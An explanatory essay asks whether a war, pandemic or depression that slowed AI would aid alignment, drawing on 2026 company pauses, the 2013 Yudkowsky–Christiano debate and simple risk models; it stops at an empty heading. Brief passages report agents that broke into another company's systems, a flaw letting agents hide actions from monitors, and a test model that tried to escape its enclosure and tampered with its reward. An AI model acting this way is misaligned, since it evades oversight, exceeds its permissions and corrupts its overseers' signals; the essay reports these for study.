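# Would a catastrophe that slowed AI help alignment more than capabilities?

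## What a catastrophe would have to do to help alignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) research depends on computer chips, electricity, skilled people and investors' money, so a war, a pandemic or an economic depression could slow it without anyone deciding to. Some people who fear that AI systems will escape human control think such a delay could help by leaving more time to learn how to make those systems do what people intend. Others expect the delay to do harm because AI safety research is a small field that relies largely on donations. They think it would shrink faster than the industry, and that work on more powerful AI would restart first, funded by armed forces.

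The question is only how a catastrophe would affect AI. Wars and pandemics kill people, depressions ruin them, and no finding about AI research would make any of these something to hope for.

### Two kinds of research and what they use up

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for example by training larger models (a model is the trained program at the core of an AI system), finding more efficient training methods or teaching models to use tools such as web browsers. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. Its core is alignment research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as "the work of making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". OpenAI pairs alignment with two other safeguards: monitoring, which catches bad behaviour as it happens, and security, which limits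 what a system can reach.

The line between alignment and capabilities research is blurry. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in an essay series on the alignment problem that someone who fears alignment research might lead to capability breakthroughs could argue for stopping it too during a pause, though he does not argue for this himself.

Companies work on both capabilities and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the strongest ("frontier") systems and employ safety researchers who share a payroll and chips with their capabilities researchers. University groups also contribute to both, mostly with smaller models, since few universities can afford frontier training. Non-profits and government institutes concentrate on safety. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examine the companies' systems from outside. According to The Straits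 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they reported several new weaknesses inside OpenAI in October 2026, including one that AI agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000, began with technical alignment work and now puts most of its effort into policy.

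Alignment and capabilities research share more of the same resources than a newcomer might expect. They differ most obviously in compute, the processing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and no safety project needs as many. But safety work also uses substantial compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Some alignment experiments also need near-frontier models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a large model on 80 real practice tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test enclosure, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward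 signal. Anthropic's public models did nothing comparable in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment required a powerful model, the infrastructure to train it and a library of flawed tasks from earlier training runs.

People are the other scarce input. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and puts much of his hope in AI systems that would do alignment research themselves. If he is right, the safety field's need for chips will grow, and a disaster that cut off compute would also cut off much of its workforce.

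Revenue and investors fund both capabilities and safety work inside companies. Outside the companies, non-profits rely mainly on donors and government institutes on public budgets, all of them small compared with what the companies spend. Outside researchers also need access to the strongest models and the systems around them, which they cannot buy. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but both said they had not verified the fixes.

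### Why the balance matters and not the delay alone

More time could help because, as Carlsmith argues, developers must learn at each stage of AI development how to make the next stage safe, and they fail if they run out of time first. But the time helps only if somebody uses it to learn something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risk could keep up, and added that they would have to use the time wisely. Anthropic wrote in a later post that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance.

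This comparison is called differential progress, meaning how far safety research advances relative to capabilities research, rather than how fast either moves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a disaster halves the speed of capabilities research for 24 months, so that developers complete 12 months' worth of work and AI reaches every later milestone a year late. If safety research also runs at half speed, alignment researchers know as much at each of those milestones as they would have known without the disaster. If safety research runs at three quarters of its normal speed, it completes 18 months' worth of work and is six months further along at each milestone than it would have been without the disaster. At one quarter speed, it completes six months' worth and is six months further behind.

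A catastrophe would help alignment only if it hurt capabilities research proportionally more than safety research and the difference lasted through the recovery.

Carlsmith observes that delay also leaves people and civilisation exposed to other risks, so a slowdown does more harm if the world grows more dangerous while it lasts. He has deliberate slowdowns in mind, but if a war or pandemic caused the slowdown, those risks would already be high when it began.

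### Pauses that somebody chooses

A deliberate pause is a slowdown in AI development that developers or governments choose and can steer. An involuntary pause is one that an outside disaster causes without anyone deciding to slow down.

In 2026 two developers steered work toward safety while delaying some training. After a group of its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued, and safety and alignment work moved first into the newly secured computing environments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six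 weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company kept small-scale internal research running, had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic had earlier used a deliberate pause to repair its training. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for roughly a month so that staff could test and fix them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as loopholes that allowed cheating, and returned those tasks to use only after fixing them. They could do this because they were still able to work and the chips still had power. A month-long blackout that stopped the same training would have delayed it just as long but might have left all the faults in place.

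Proposals for much longer pauses depend on the same control. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt on frontier AI until the field is justifiably confident that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades of research. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a total stop for that long and treats continued alignment research on real AI systems as the main purpose of a slowdown. He also warns against picturing restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. An involuntary pause would probably follow that pattern, because it would end when chips and money returned, regardless of what alignment researchers had learned.

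An involuntary pause caused by a worldwide chip shortage would slow many rivals at once without a treaty. Deliberate pauses struggle to do this because whoever slows down alone loses ground to competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With international agreements, signatories may also cheat and other countries may refuse to join. A chip shortage need not slow rivals equally, though, and a war might spare one side's laboratories altogether.

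A company that lost half its chips in a disaster could still choose to give the rest to its safety team. But it would be deciding while its revenue fell or a government demanded weapons, and that pressure would make it hard to be patient.

### Three scales of disaster

"Catastrophe" covers events that would do very different things to AI research, so it helps to separate them by what they leave standing.

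A financial shock is a crash or a depression that leaves chip plants, data centres and staff in place but makes money scarce. A mild example was under way in November 2026. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) reports that on 20 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.3% amid worries about a possible slowdown in data-centre construction, and the newly listed shares of Anthropic lost 9.3%. An analyst it quotes considered the underlying American economy solid, and noted that only five of the 15 comparable slides since 1983 had become falls of 20% or more. The slide was far milder than a depression, but it shows that investors can turn against AI while laboratories and power stations are working normally.

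A regional disruption is a war or pandemic that interferes with supply and staffing but leaves most of the industry's facilities in place. Chips arrive late or go to other buyers, and researchers fall ill, lose their visas or are called up for military service. Developers keep the hardware they already own, so it matters how much research they can do on old chips.

Destruction here means a war or collapse that wrecks chip plants or power grids. Frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from what Carlsmith calls "a very specific supply chain". He cites this as a source of leverage for governments that want to restrain AI, but it also means that losing a few sites could stop the supply of new chips. Existing chips would be useless without electricity.

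One disaster can pass through several of these scales. A regional war, for example, may set off a crash and then spread to the places where chips are made. Each scale also affects alignment and capabilities differently. A shortage of money threatens any organisation that relies on regular grants, while a shortage of chips most hurts whoever needs the most chips, usually the capabilities side.

### The quantities that decide the answer

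Whether a disaster would help or harm alignment depends on six quantities, each with a letter so that a formula can combine them.

| Quantity | What it measures | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shock length (D) | Months for which the disaster holds research below its normal rate | Statistics on recovery from past wars, pandemics and depressions; forecasts |
| Capability rate (c) | Fraction of its normal speed at which capabilities research runs during the shock | Measurements of what AI research can do without new chips; the record of AI during the pandemic of 2020 and the war of 2026 |
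| Safety rate (f) | Fraction of its normal speed at which safety research runs during the shock | Funding records; the same two shocks |
| Regained time (G) | Months of normal capabilities progress that developers recover through faster catch-up after the shock | Statistics on rebounds; measurements of progress in methods |
| Lasting safety capacity (r) | Fraction of its former strength at which safety research runs after the shock | Funding records; case studies of lost know-how |
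| Caution at restart | How much risk decision-makers accept when development resumes | Case studies of wartime secrecy, military sponsorship and emergencies; expert judgement |

The length of the shock determines how much is at stake, and the two rates determine whether alignment or capabilities gains while it lasts. Quantities that describe the aftermath, such as regained time, are easier to overlook. Regained time depends on overhang, meaning chips or ideas that pile up unused during a pause and allow a jump when it ends. If researchers spend a chip shortage devising better training methods, they may apply them all at once when the chips come back and make up part of the delay. Safety researchers would then have fewer months to study each new generation of models.

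A modest but lasting loss of safety capacity can outweigh a gain made during the shock, because the loss accumulates. A safety field that recovers to only four fifths of its former strength loses more than two months of work every year compared with before. Money alone may not restore the lost capacity, because part of what a research group knows is tacit knowledge, which people hold through practice and documents do not fully convey.

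Caution at restart is the hardest of the six to quantify, and it could override the others. After the deliberate pauses of 2026, OpenAI demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and Anthropic, according to Mynavi News, intended to postpone its next model again in January if its safeguards were still inadequate. But a government that restarted AI development in the middle of a war could have an extra year of alignment research and still choose to run a system that its own researchers advised against.

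## The argument that slower growth is safer, and the replies

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked on the web forum LessWrong whether slower economic growth might improve humanity's chances with advanced AI. He had been brought up to see growth as a very large part of human welfare, and he still thought that was a good approximation for a world without superhuman AI. But he worried that growth would bring dangerous AI forward by more than it brought forward the knowledge of how to control it.

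His argument is probably the clearest anyone has given for expecting an involuntary pause to help alignment. But he made it when alignment researchers had no powerful models to experiment on, and several of its assumptions have become less plausible since.

### Work that has to happen in order

Yudkowsky pictured a race between "friendly" and unfriendly AI. A friendly AI would keep goals that are good for people even while it improved itself. An unfriendly AI would be any comparably powerful system without that property.

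He expected friendly AI to need a mathematical theory of how a system can rewrite itself without its goals drifting, and a way to give it the right goals to begin with. Researchers would reach these through insights that build on one another, and adding people does little to speed up such serial work. Unfriendly AI seemed to him easier to divide up. Many teams could develop pieces in parallel, and somebody could combine them without understanding why the result worked. He also thought unfriendly AI gained more from raw computing power.

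Growth gives both alignment and capabilities research more people, money and chips. A made-up example shows why he thought this would help capabilities more. Suppose alignment takes ten insights that must come one after another, at two years each, so the work lasts 20 years however many people join. Dangerous AI takes 1,000 team-years of work, which any number of teams can share. If the economy supports 50 teams, dangerous AI arrives in 20 years, just as the alignment researchers finish. If faster growth supports 100 teams, it arrives in ten years, when they have five insights. If slower growth supports only 25, it arrives in 40 years, 20 years after they finish.

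Yudkowsky therefore said he would prefer dangerous AI to arrive in 2055 rather than 2035. He did not recommend deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought would achieve very little and often be risky. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should promote growth when given the chance. When war came up in the debate, he said it differed from poverty in many ways.

An involuntary pause would reproduce the benefit in the example only if the people working through the ten insights continued while the 50 teams shrank, so that the safety rate stayed near 1 as the capability rate fell. A recession might do that if a few theorists kept their jobs. A war that conscripted those theorists would stop their work too.

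### Christiano's doubts and Yudkowsky's odds

Paul Christiano, who later ran an alignment team at OpenAI, thought the argument depended on a very long list of claims. He named five of them, and Yudkowsky gave odds in reply.

| Claim, as Christiano listed it | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly or unfriendly matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
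| This will happen quite soon, and relevant AI work has begun | Beside the point, since even 80 years would not let him relax |
| The outcome depends mainly on whether researchers have a theory of stable goals | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, taken together with the next claim |
| That theory is hard chiefly because so much of the work must happen in sequence | See above |
| An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel AI research is | 10:1 or better, if the first claim is true |

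Christiano could not see how anyone could give any of these five claims a probability above one half, and he put the chance that all five hold below 1%. Five even chances multiply to about 3%, so he must have put some of them well below half. He also thought the effect would be tiny even if the story were true. By his rough figures, a year of 1% higher productivity would then make the future about 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% after allowing for the 1% chance that the story holds, which is smaller than almost any other effect of growth.

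Yudkowsky objected that almost any event looks improbable when someone breaks it into a list of things that must all happen and leaves out the other routes to the same result. A moon landing would look impossible on such a list. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was in fact describing one specific causal path, whereas denying that path leaves open many different possibilities and so can't be broken into a list in the same way.

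Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds as though they were independent gives between one half and two thirds. He thought even that overcomplicated the question, which for him depended on whether friendly or unfriendly AI research is easier to split among many teams. The case that unfriendly AI research is easier to split seemed stronger to him. He conceded that the claims about theory were the weakest part of his argument, and that growth might have other good effects large enough to reverse the conclusion.

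Both men's numbers are only informed opinion. Christiano's other objection matters more for a catastrophe. He guessed that growth lowers the risk of war, and that this benefit is several orders of magnitude larger than any harm from making AI research more parallel. He said that people trying to win a war or avert social collapse make decisions that serve everyone's welfare less well, so they run a less safe AI or follow a less safe line of research. He added that policymakers in an emergency are less likely to coordinate AI researchers or pay for safety work.

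Yudkowsky doubted that moderately slower growth leads to world wars. He also had a low opinion of leaders in peacetime, and asked how faster growth would help anyone decide correctly to delay an AI when it left less time to think beforehand. These are fair replies about growth, but they do not help much when a war causes the slowdown, because it then no longer matters whether slow growth leads to war. Christiano's account of decisions under pressure applies directly in that case, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to think that a world at war would handle AI well.

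### Does growth make research more parallel?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, granted Yudkowsky his other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. If the population stays about the same, the economy grows because each person gets more done. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores completes more work in a career before a newcomer has to take over and learn everything from scratch. One person can then do, in sequence, work that several people would have shared, which is what Yudkowsky thought alignment needed.

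In the example above, growth that doubled everyone's output would cut the time needed for each insight from two years to one. Dangerous AI would arrive in 10 years instead of 20, but alignment would also be ready in 10.

Her reasoning also applies in reverse. A depression or pandemic that makes each researcher less productive makes every step in the chain take longer, and one that kills or scatters researchers leaves their work to people who have to start again.

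Which of them is right depends on whether more money adds teams working in parallel or speeds up each project. AI companies have hired many more people and bought far more chips since 2013, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of more teams working side by side. But researchers also use AI tools that let one person do more, and if AI systems take over much of alignment research, as Carlsmith hopes, a single project could get through many steps quickly.

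### Dangers that accumulate and dangers met once

In an essay on progress and prosperity, Christiano suggested that if the world of 1800 had magically turned into the world of 1900, people in the 19th century would have had much better lives, but everything afterwards would have happened in much the same way, a hundred years earlier. He argued that because people create nearly all the problems that could permanently damage the future, faster progress brings those problems forward almost as much as the means of solving them. He concluded that differential progress was about ten times as important as overall progress.

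On that view, a disaster that slowed all research evenly would greatly harm the people who lived through it but make little difference to how AI turned out. One reader objected that the timing of asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions does not depend on what humanity has learned. Christiano put the risk from such natural disasters, together with hostile aliens, below 0.01% a year, so a ten-year delay would add less than 0.1%.

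The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this distinction its usual names in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk is a danger that grows the longer people remain in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and going faster does not reduce it in proportion. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

Bostrom then imagined a lever that would speed up or slow down all technological and economic development. Someone worried mostly about state risks should want to get through the dangerous period quickly. Someone worried mostly about the step to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prefer more time to prepare. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, says Bostrom disliked fast progress in hardware largely because he thought the dangers of waiting were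 low compared with those of the transition. The notes question this using the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space, since astronomers see no sign of any. If that obstacle still lies ahead and comes before AI, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. This argument is very speculative. A simpler objection is that Bostrom was weighing the dangers of ordinary years, and a war or pandemic would raise them.

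In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik shared the intuition that slower growth is safer. He noted that crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects, and that if medieval people had rushed to the verge of building general AI, they would have lacked centuries of improvement in philosophy and political institutions. He then asked whether a society gains more wisdom per unit of economic growth when growth is fast or slow.

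Whether slower growth is safer depends partly on what brings AI about. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, a depression postpones it, and people may use the extra years well. If it arrives once the world has produced a certain total amount of goods and services over its whole history, a stagnant decade still brings it closer, while institutions stand still or decay. AI research probably depends on both current and accumulated output. In a slump, a company that needs a bigger data centre has to wait for the money, but researchers keep making discoveries at whatever pace they can, and earlier discoveries are not lost.

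Tomasik also warned that if people pursuing technological breakthroughs kept their pace while the rest of society slowed down to reflect, cautious people would have less chance of influencing the outcome. A disaster could easily have this effect even if no one slowed down to reflect.

### Armies, donors and voters

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky in 2013 doubted that a weaker economy would slow AI. One argued that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would reduce growth but strongly speed up research with both civilian and military uses. The same commenter thought defence departments mattered more than companies such as Google, because states had traditionally spent far more on research. Another commenter, whose reply Tomasik also quotes, suggested that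 companies would be more willing than a nation at war to settle for AI that works only as a tool.

The remark about spending is out of date, since private companies now train the strongest models. But a government at war could direct those companies instead of building its own laboratories, which makes a wartime speed-up easier to imagine than it was in 2013, whatever the record of past wars shows. Poverty can also cut military spending. Tomasik cites the arms-control expert Steven Pifer's suggestion that worsening economic conditions might make Russia more willing to give up nuclear weapons it would struggle to pay for. But he adds that a country with a tight budget might instead keep developing a technology and drop the risk analysis as a luxury.

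Another commenter asked whether non-profits do disproportionately badly in recessions. If they do, Yudkowsky's argument is weaker, because the patient theorists in his account worked at donation-funded places like his own institute. Someone else argued that slowing the whole world would change only the date on which one kind of AI wins the race, unless Yudkowsky and his colleagues somehow kept up their former pace while everybody else slowed down.

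The field's small size could also be an advantage. One reply to Yudkowsky argued that a modest amount of extra money or talent would matter far more to friendly AI research than to the rest of AI. By the same reasoning, a few determined donors could protect much of the field from a recession with a sum that would be trivial to the industry. But they might not do so while their own wealth was falling.

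One commenter expected a slump, especially in a democracy, to make people more willing to accept technological risks in the hope of restoring growth, and less willing to fund or listen to anyone urging caution. Another wanted a society with high trust and little scarcity to develop advanced AI, and feared that prolonged stagnation would make people bitter and cutthroat. These are guesses about human behaviour, and what people have done in real emergencies is better evidence.

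### What changes when alignment research is experimental

Christiano's second claim, that relevant AI work had already begun, looked doubtful in 2013 and is plainly true now. He used it to question whether a brief change in the economy could affect AI much. If a million skilled workers appeared for one year and then left, he wrote, AI research would not obviously become more parallel unless much of the important work fell in that year. A shock in the late 2020s would come while the important work was being done, so it could have a much larger effect than he allowed, in either direction.

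The idea that alignment is mostly serial theory has held up less well. Many alignment researchers now do work closer to Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed practice tasks. They train or obtain a model, look for bad behaviour and try out remedies. Different teams can run such experiments at the same time, and more chips allow more of them.

Some alignment work still has to happen in order, for a reason Yudkowsky did not stress. Researchers cannot study how a model misbehaves until someone has trained it, and what they learn from it is useful only if they learn it before the next generation arrives. Unlike a blackout, a shortage of new chips that postponed the next generation would leave researchers their existing models and give them longer to study each one. This seems to be the strongest surviving version of the 2013 argument. The benefit would probably shrink as the delay went on, because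 researchers would run out of new things to learn from the same models.

Yudkowsky's claim about computing power is half right today. Capabilities research still uses far more of it, but alignment researchers also need chips and may be the last to get them in a shortage. Tomasik lists four further reasons Bostrom gave in 2014 to fear plentiful hardware: cheap computing power would bring AI sooner, favour brute-force methods that are harder to understand, let more groups join the race, and build up an overhang that could make progress abrupt. A shortage would ease the first three problems while it lasted, but it could worsen the overhang, for example if factories recovered while researchers were still unable to use the chips.

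Developers have not waited for a theory of stable goals. They train models, monitor them and fix the problems they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic did during their pauses in 2026. Yudkowsky could still be right that this approach will fail for systems much more capable than today's. But if he is, the theory may be decades away, and a disaster that delayed AI by a year or two would provide only a small part of the time he thought necessary.

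### Nuclear war as a delay

A few years before the current generation of chatbots, Yudkowsky had become openly pessimistic, and some readers drew extreme conclusions from his premises. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a forum post that its author no longer endorses, asked what to do if advanced AI was coming soon and current alignment research was nowhere near ready. It suggested slowing AI through persuasion, export controls and public opinion, and having the United States back agreed research norms with its full diplomatic, economic and military power.

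The author also wanted to raise alignment spending twentyfold, from $100 million to $2 billion a year. The post's "wild guess" is that research progress grows with the square root of spending, so this would produce about 22 years of progress in five. By the same guess, a disaster that wiped out three quarters of the field's funding would only halve its rate of progress.

One commenter replied that anyone who accepted such premises and judged actions purely by their consequences should want an all-out nuclear war between the United States and China, which the commenter thought very unlikely to destroy humanity. Another participant objected that a nuclear war would only postpone the problem, and would probably leave civilisation in an even worse position to solve alignment when the problem came back. The same person was interested in the commenter's idea of preparing AI safety organisations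 to survive a disaster. A third person warned that destroying chips could create an overhang once manufacturers replaced them, but then became less sure, because the result would depend on how much hardware was lost, for how long, and the political conditions.

In a separate discussion, one person guessed that a nuclear war had a low probability of delaying AI by hundreds or thousands of years. They described this as basically a delaying tactic and preferred to work on other kinds of AI that might be easier to make safe.

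The deaths of millions or billions of people are reason enough not to want such a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth doesn't support it either. He valued extra years because researchers would spend them working on alignment, and people struggling to find food after a nuclear war would not be doing that. A thousand years without alignment research would bring no progress on the problem, and survivors might forget some of what had already been learned. Writers who have considered recovery from a collapse also disagree about whether the new societies would be as democratic and cooperative as today's, and those societies would decide how to build AI the second time.

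### Why a later date is not the same as a delay

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI systems might fully automate AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045), without assuming that a catastrophe causes the delay. It argues that an AI takeover is less likely at the later dates because more people and money would have gone into preventing one, scientists would know more, and AI would probably improve more gradually once it began to do its own research. Gradual improvement matters because the most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them, which becomes difficult if capabilities jump. The main counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe. It gains a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

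Forethought also counts what Bostrom calls a state risk, since a catastrophic war or an engineered pandemic has more years in which to happen if superintelligence comes late. Assuming no AI takeover and no extreme concentration of power, one author put the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century at 97% if automation came in 2027 and 95% if it came in 2045. The other put it at 98.5% and 95.5%. Both nonetheless thought the future would be worth most if automation came in 2035, about 30–50% more than in 2027 and 55–90% more than in 2045, largely because they expected greater Chinese influence at the latest date and a greater risk of extreme concentration of power at the earliest. They call the estimates rough and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

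These results do not support an involuntary pause. Forethought expects progress to be more gradual at later dates partly because a late arrival would suggest that AI is hard to improve. If a war postponed AI for eight years, the delay would not be evidence of that. AI would be as easy to improve as before, and an overhang could make progress faster when it resumed.

The safety field also keeps growing over the years Forethought considers. Forethought cites annual growth of 10–25% for effective altruism, a charitable movement that has supplied many of the field's researchers and donors. At those rates, the movement would be two to six times as large after eight years. A depression that held it at its present size would remove much of the reason the later date looks safer. Forethought also expects that, over time, governments will become more likely to control AI projects and safety researchers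 will find it harder to reach the people in charge. A war could cause both changes within months.

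## Models that calculate when a pause lowers risk

The arguments about slower growth depend on how much safety research people would finish before dangerous AI arrives. A short formula can calculate that amount for a given disaster from the quantities defined earlier. Nobody has measured most of those quantities well, so the numbers in the next few paragraphs are illustrations, not estimates.

### Counting months of safety work

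Let T be the months of normal capabilities work left before developers build dangerous systems. Without a shock, safety researchers get T months of work at their normal pace before that point. With a shock, they get

fD + r(T − cD − G)

months' worth. The first term is the work they do during the shock, which lasts D months and holds them to a fraction f of their normal speed. The bracket is the time left once the shock ends. Developers started with T months of work to do, completed cD of it during the shock and will make up another G through faster catch-up. Safety researchers work through the remaining months at a fraction r of their former strength. Dangerous systems arrive in month D + T − cD − G, counted from the start of the shock.

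Suppose a disaster lasts 24 months and slows capabilities research to a quarter of its normal speed. Developers complete six months' worth of work in that time and later make up three of the 18 lost months, so dangerous systems arrive 15 months late in every row of this table.

| Capabilities work left (T) | Safety rate (f) | Lasting safety capacity (r) | Safety work without the shock | Safety work with the shock | Change |
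|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| 48 months | 0.5 | 0.9 | 48 | 47.1 | −0.9 |
| 48 months | 0.25 | 1 | 48 | 45 | −3 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24 | 25.5 | +1.5 |

The top row shows a case favorable to safety research, which runs twice as fast as capabilities research during the shock and then recovers completely. Even so, a 15-month delay adds only three months of safety work, because safety researchers lose 12 months' worth during the shock.

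If the field comes back at 90% of its former strength, few people would notice the loss in any one year. Over the following 39 months, though, it would add up to 3.9 months of work, which more than cancels the gain.

When both kinds of research fall to a quarter of their normal speed, safety research still ends up three months behind because developers later regain three months. With full recovery, safety research gains only if f exceeds c + G/D, which is 0.375 here. The formula includes a catch-up only for developers, on the assumption that idle chips and waiting investment would mostly help them. If safety researchers also returned with a backlog of ideas and caught up, the loss would shrink or vanish.

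In the bottom row, dangerous systems are 24 months of work away. The safety field suffers the same lasting 10% loss but gains 1.5 months, because the loss has only 15 months to accumulate. With these values, the gain disappears once T passes 39 months. A disaster that does slight lasting damage to the field therefore looks better the closer dangerous AI is at the time. But a field with several years left might rebuild, which a constant r does not allow for.

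### If elapsed years count too

The table counts only work done. Some progress may depend on how much time passes, either because insights must come in sequence, as Yudkowsky thought, or because legislators need time to write rules and the public needs time to get used to weaker systems. Suppose each extra month before dangerous AI is worth some fraction of a month's normal safety work, whatever researchers do in it. The delay adds 15 months in every row, so the loss of 0.9 months becomes a gain if that fraction exceeds 6%, and the loss of three months does if it exceeds 20%.

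Those thresholds are low, so anyone who puts much weight on elapsed time will tend to favour delay even when the safety field suffers. But the extra months help only if people use them to think or to build institutions. Months that parliaments spend fighting a war or rationing food could be useless, or harmful if institutions decay.

The forum essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors' spending. In its model, people's survival depends entirely on whether donors have paid for enough research by the time developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. A later date helps because donors can invest their money and buy more research with the returns. A depression would reverse that advantage, since donors would have more time but less money. The model also assumes that donors can turn money into research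 instantly, which its author admits is unrealistic.

### What a month of pause is worth

Months of work are only a proxy for risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much risk a month of pause removes. Gan models a company that divides a growing stock of chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

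Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan treats these numbers as judgements rather than estimates, and notes that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5–10%.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a total of about 1.386. Part of the hazard comes from each month that an AI model stays in use, like Bostrom's state risk, and part from each advance to a stronger AI model, like his step risk. A pause stops the advances but leaves the current AI model running. Safety knowledge reduces both parts in proportion.

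For a short pause, the total hazard saved per month is

mA − w

where A is the hazard still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research during the pause removes, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of the 18 months, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.00235, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. As development proceeds, A shrinks and w grows. From month 15.9 a pause with safety research at its usual share of chips does more harm than good.

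The share of chips that safety researchers get during the pause determines m. Without a pause, they have 5%. Gan assumes that half of their learning needs no dedicated chips, because the company also learns by studying models already in use. If the company pauses research and gives all its chips to customers, learning continues at half speed, and by the equation a month's pause at the start saves about 0.057. If it gives the idle capabilities chips to safety research instead, learning runs at 2.16 times its usual speed and the month saves 0.255. Safety researchers then have 11 times their usual share of chips, but Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns.

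In Gan's model, a 12-month pause, started at the best date for each case, lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 55 percentage points if safety researchers get the idle chips and by about 12 if customers do. The size of these benefits depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the start, with the stock of chips frozen, would cut the probability from 75% to 40%, because the AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime could do that. The calculations are useful mainly for comparing kinds of pause, and are weak evidence of how much a pause of a given length would lower the risk.

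At the start, w divided by A is 0.0017, so by this equation an involuntary pause would lower risk even if safety research ran at only 2% of its normal speed. If it ran at half speed, the current model would have to be 25 times as dangerous as Gan assumes before a pause raised risk.

But the equation assumes that capabilities research stops completely, and that the company then continues on its original path at the same pace, with safety research as strong as before. In the formula above, c and G are then 0 and r is 1, so the change in safety work is fD, which is positive if anybody does any safety work at all. A disaster that only slowed capabilities research, set off a rapid catch-up and shrank the safety field would violate all three assumptions.

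### When safety research achieves nothing

Gan also considers the case where safety research never has any effect. In that case, if the company resumed at its old pace, a pause would only add months of exposure to the current model.

The paper gets a different result by assuming that chips keep arriving during the pause. In its scenario the stock of chips doubles every six months, so after a year's pause the company has four times as many as when it stopped. It then moves faster through the later stages, which are the most dangerous, and so spends less time exposed to them. For a 12-month pause at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard and the faster finish removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, to about 70%. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the current model is already so dangerous that waiting adds more hazard than the faster finish removes.

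This small benefit comes from an overhang, which many people fear after a pause. Gan's result depends on the assumption that an advance to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, for instance because researchers have less time to notice problems, the catch-up could raise the risk instead.

The catch-up is also large, since a 12-month pause at the start delays the final stage by only 5.2 months and the company regains the other 6.8. Under the formula for months of work, with c at 0 and r at 1, safety researchers would have to keep working at more than 57% of their normal speed during the pause to finish ahead of where they would have been without the pause.

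A pandemic that kept researchers at home while factories went on making chips might produce this pattern, but a war that destroyed chip plants would not, because there would be no extra chips when the pause ended. If safety research during that pause were useless, the pause would only add exposure to risk.

A depression that held down research budgets for years would be more like a lasting slowdown. In Gan's example, capabilities research gets 7.7% of the chips throughout, instead of the usual 50%. The company spends longer at every stage and never gets the fast finish, so the 18-month period stretches to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

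### Early pauses and late ones

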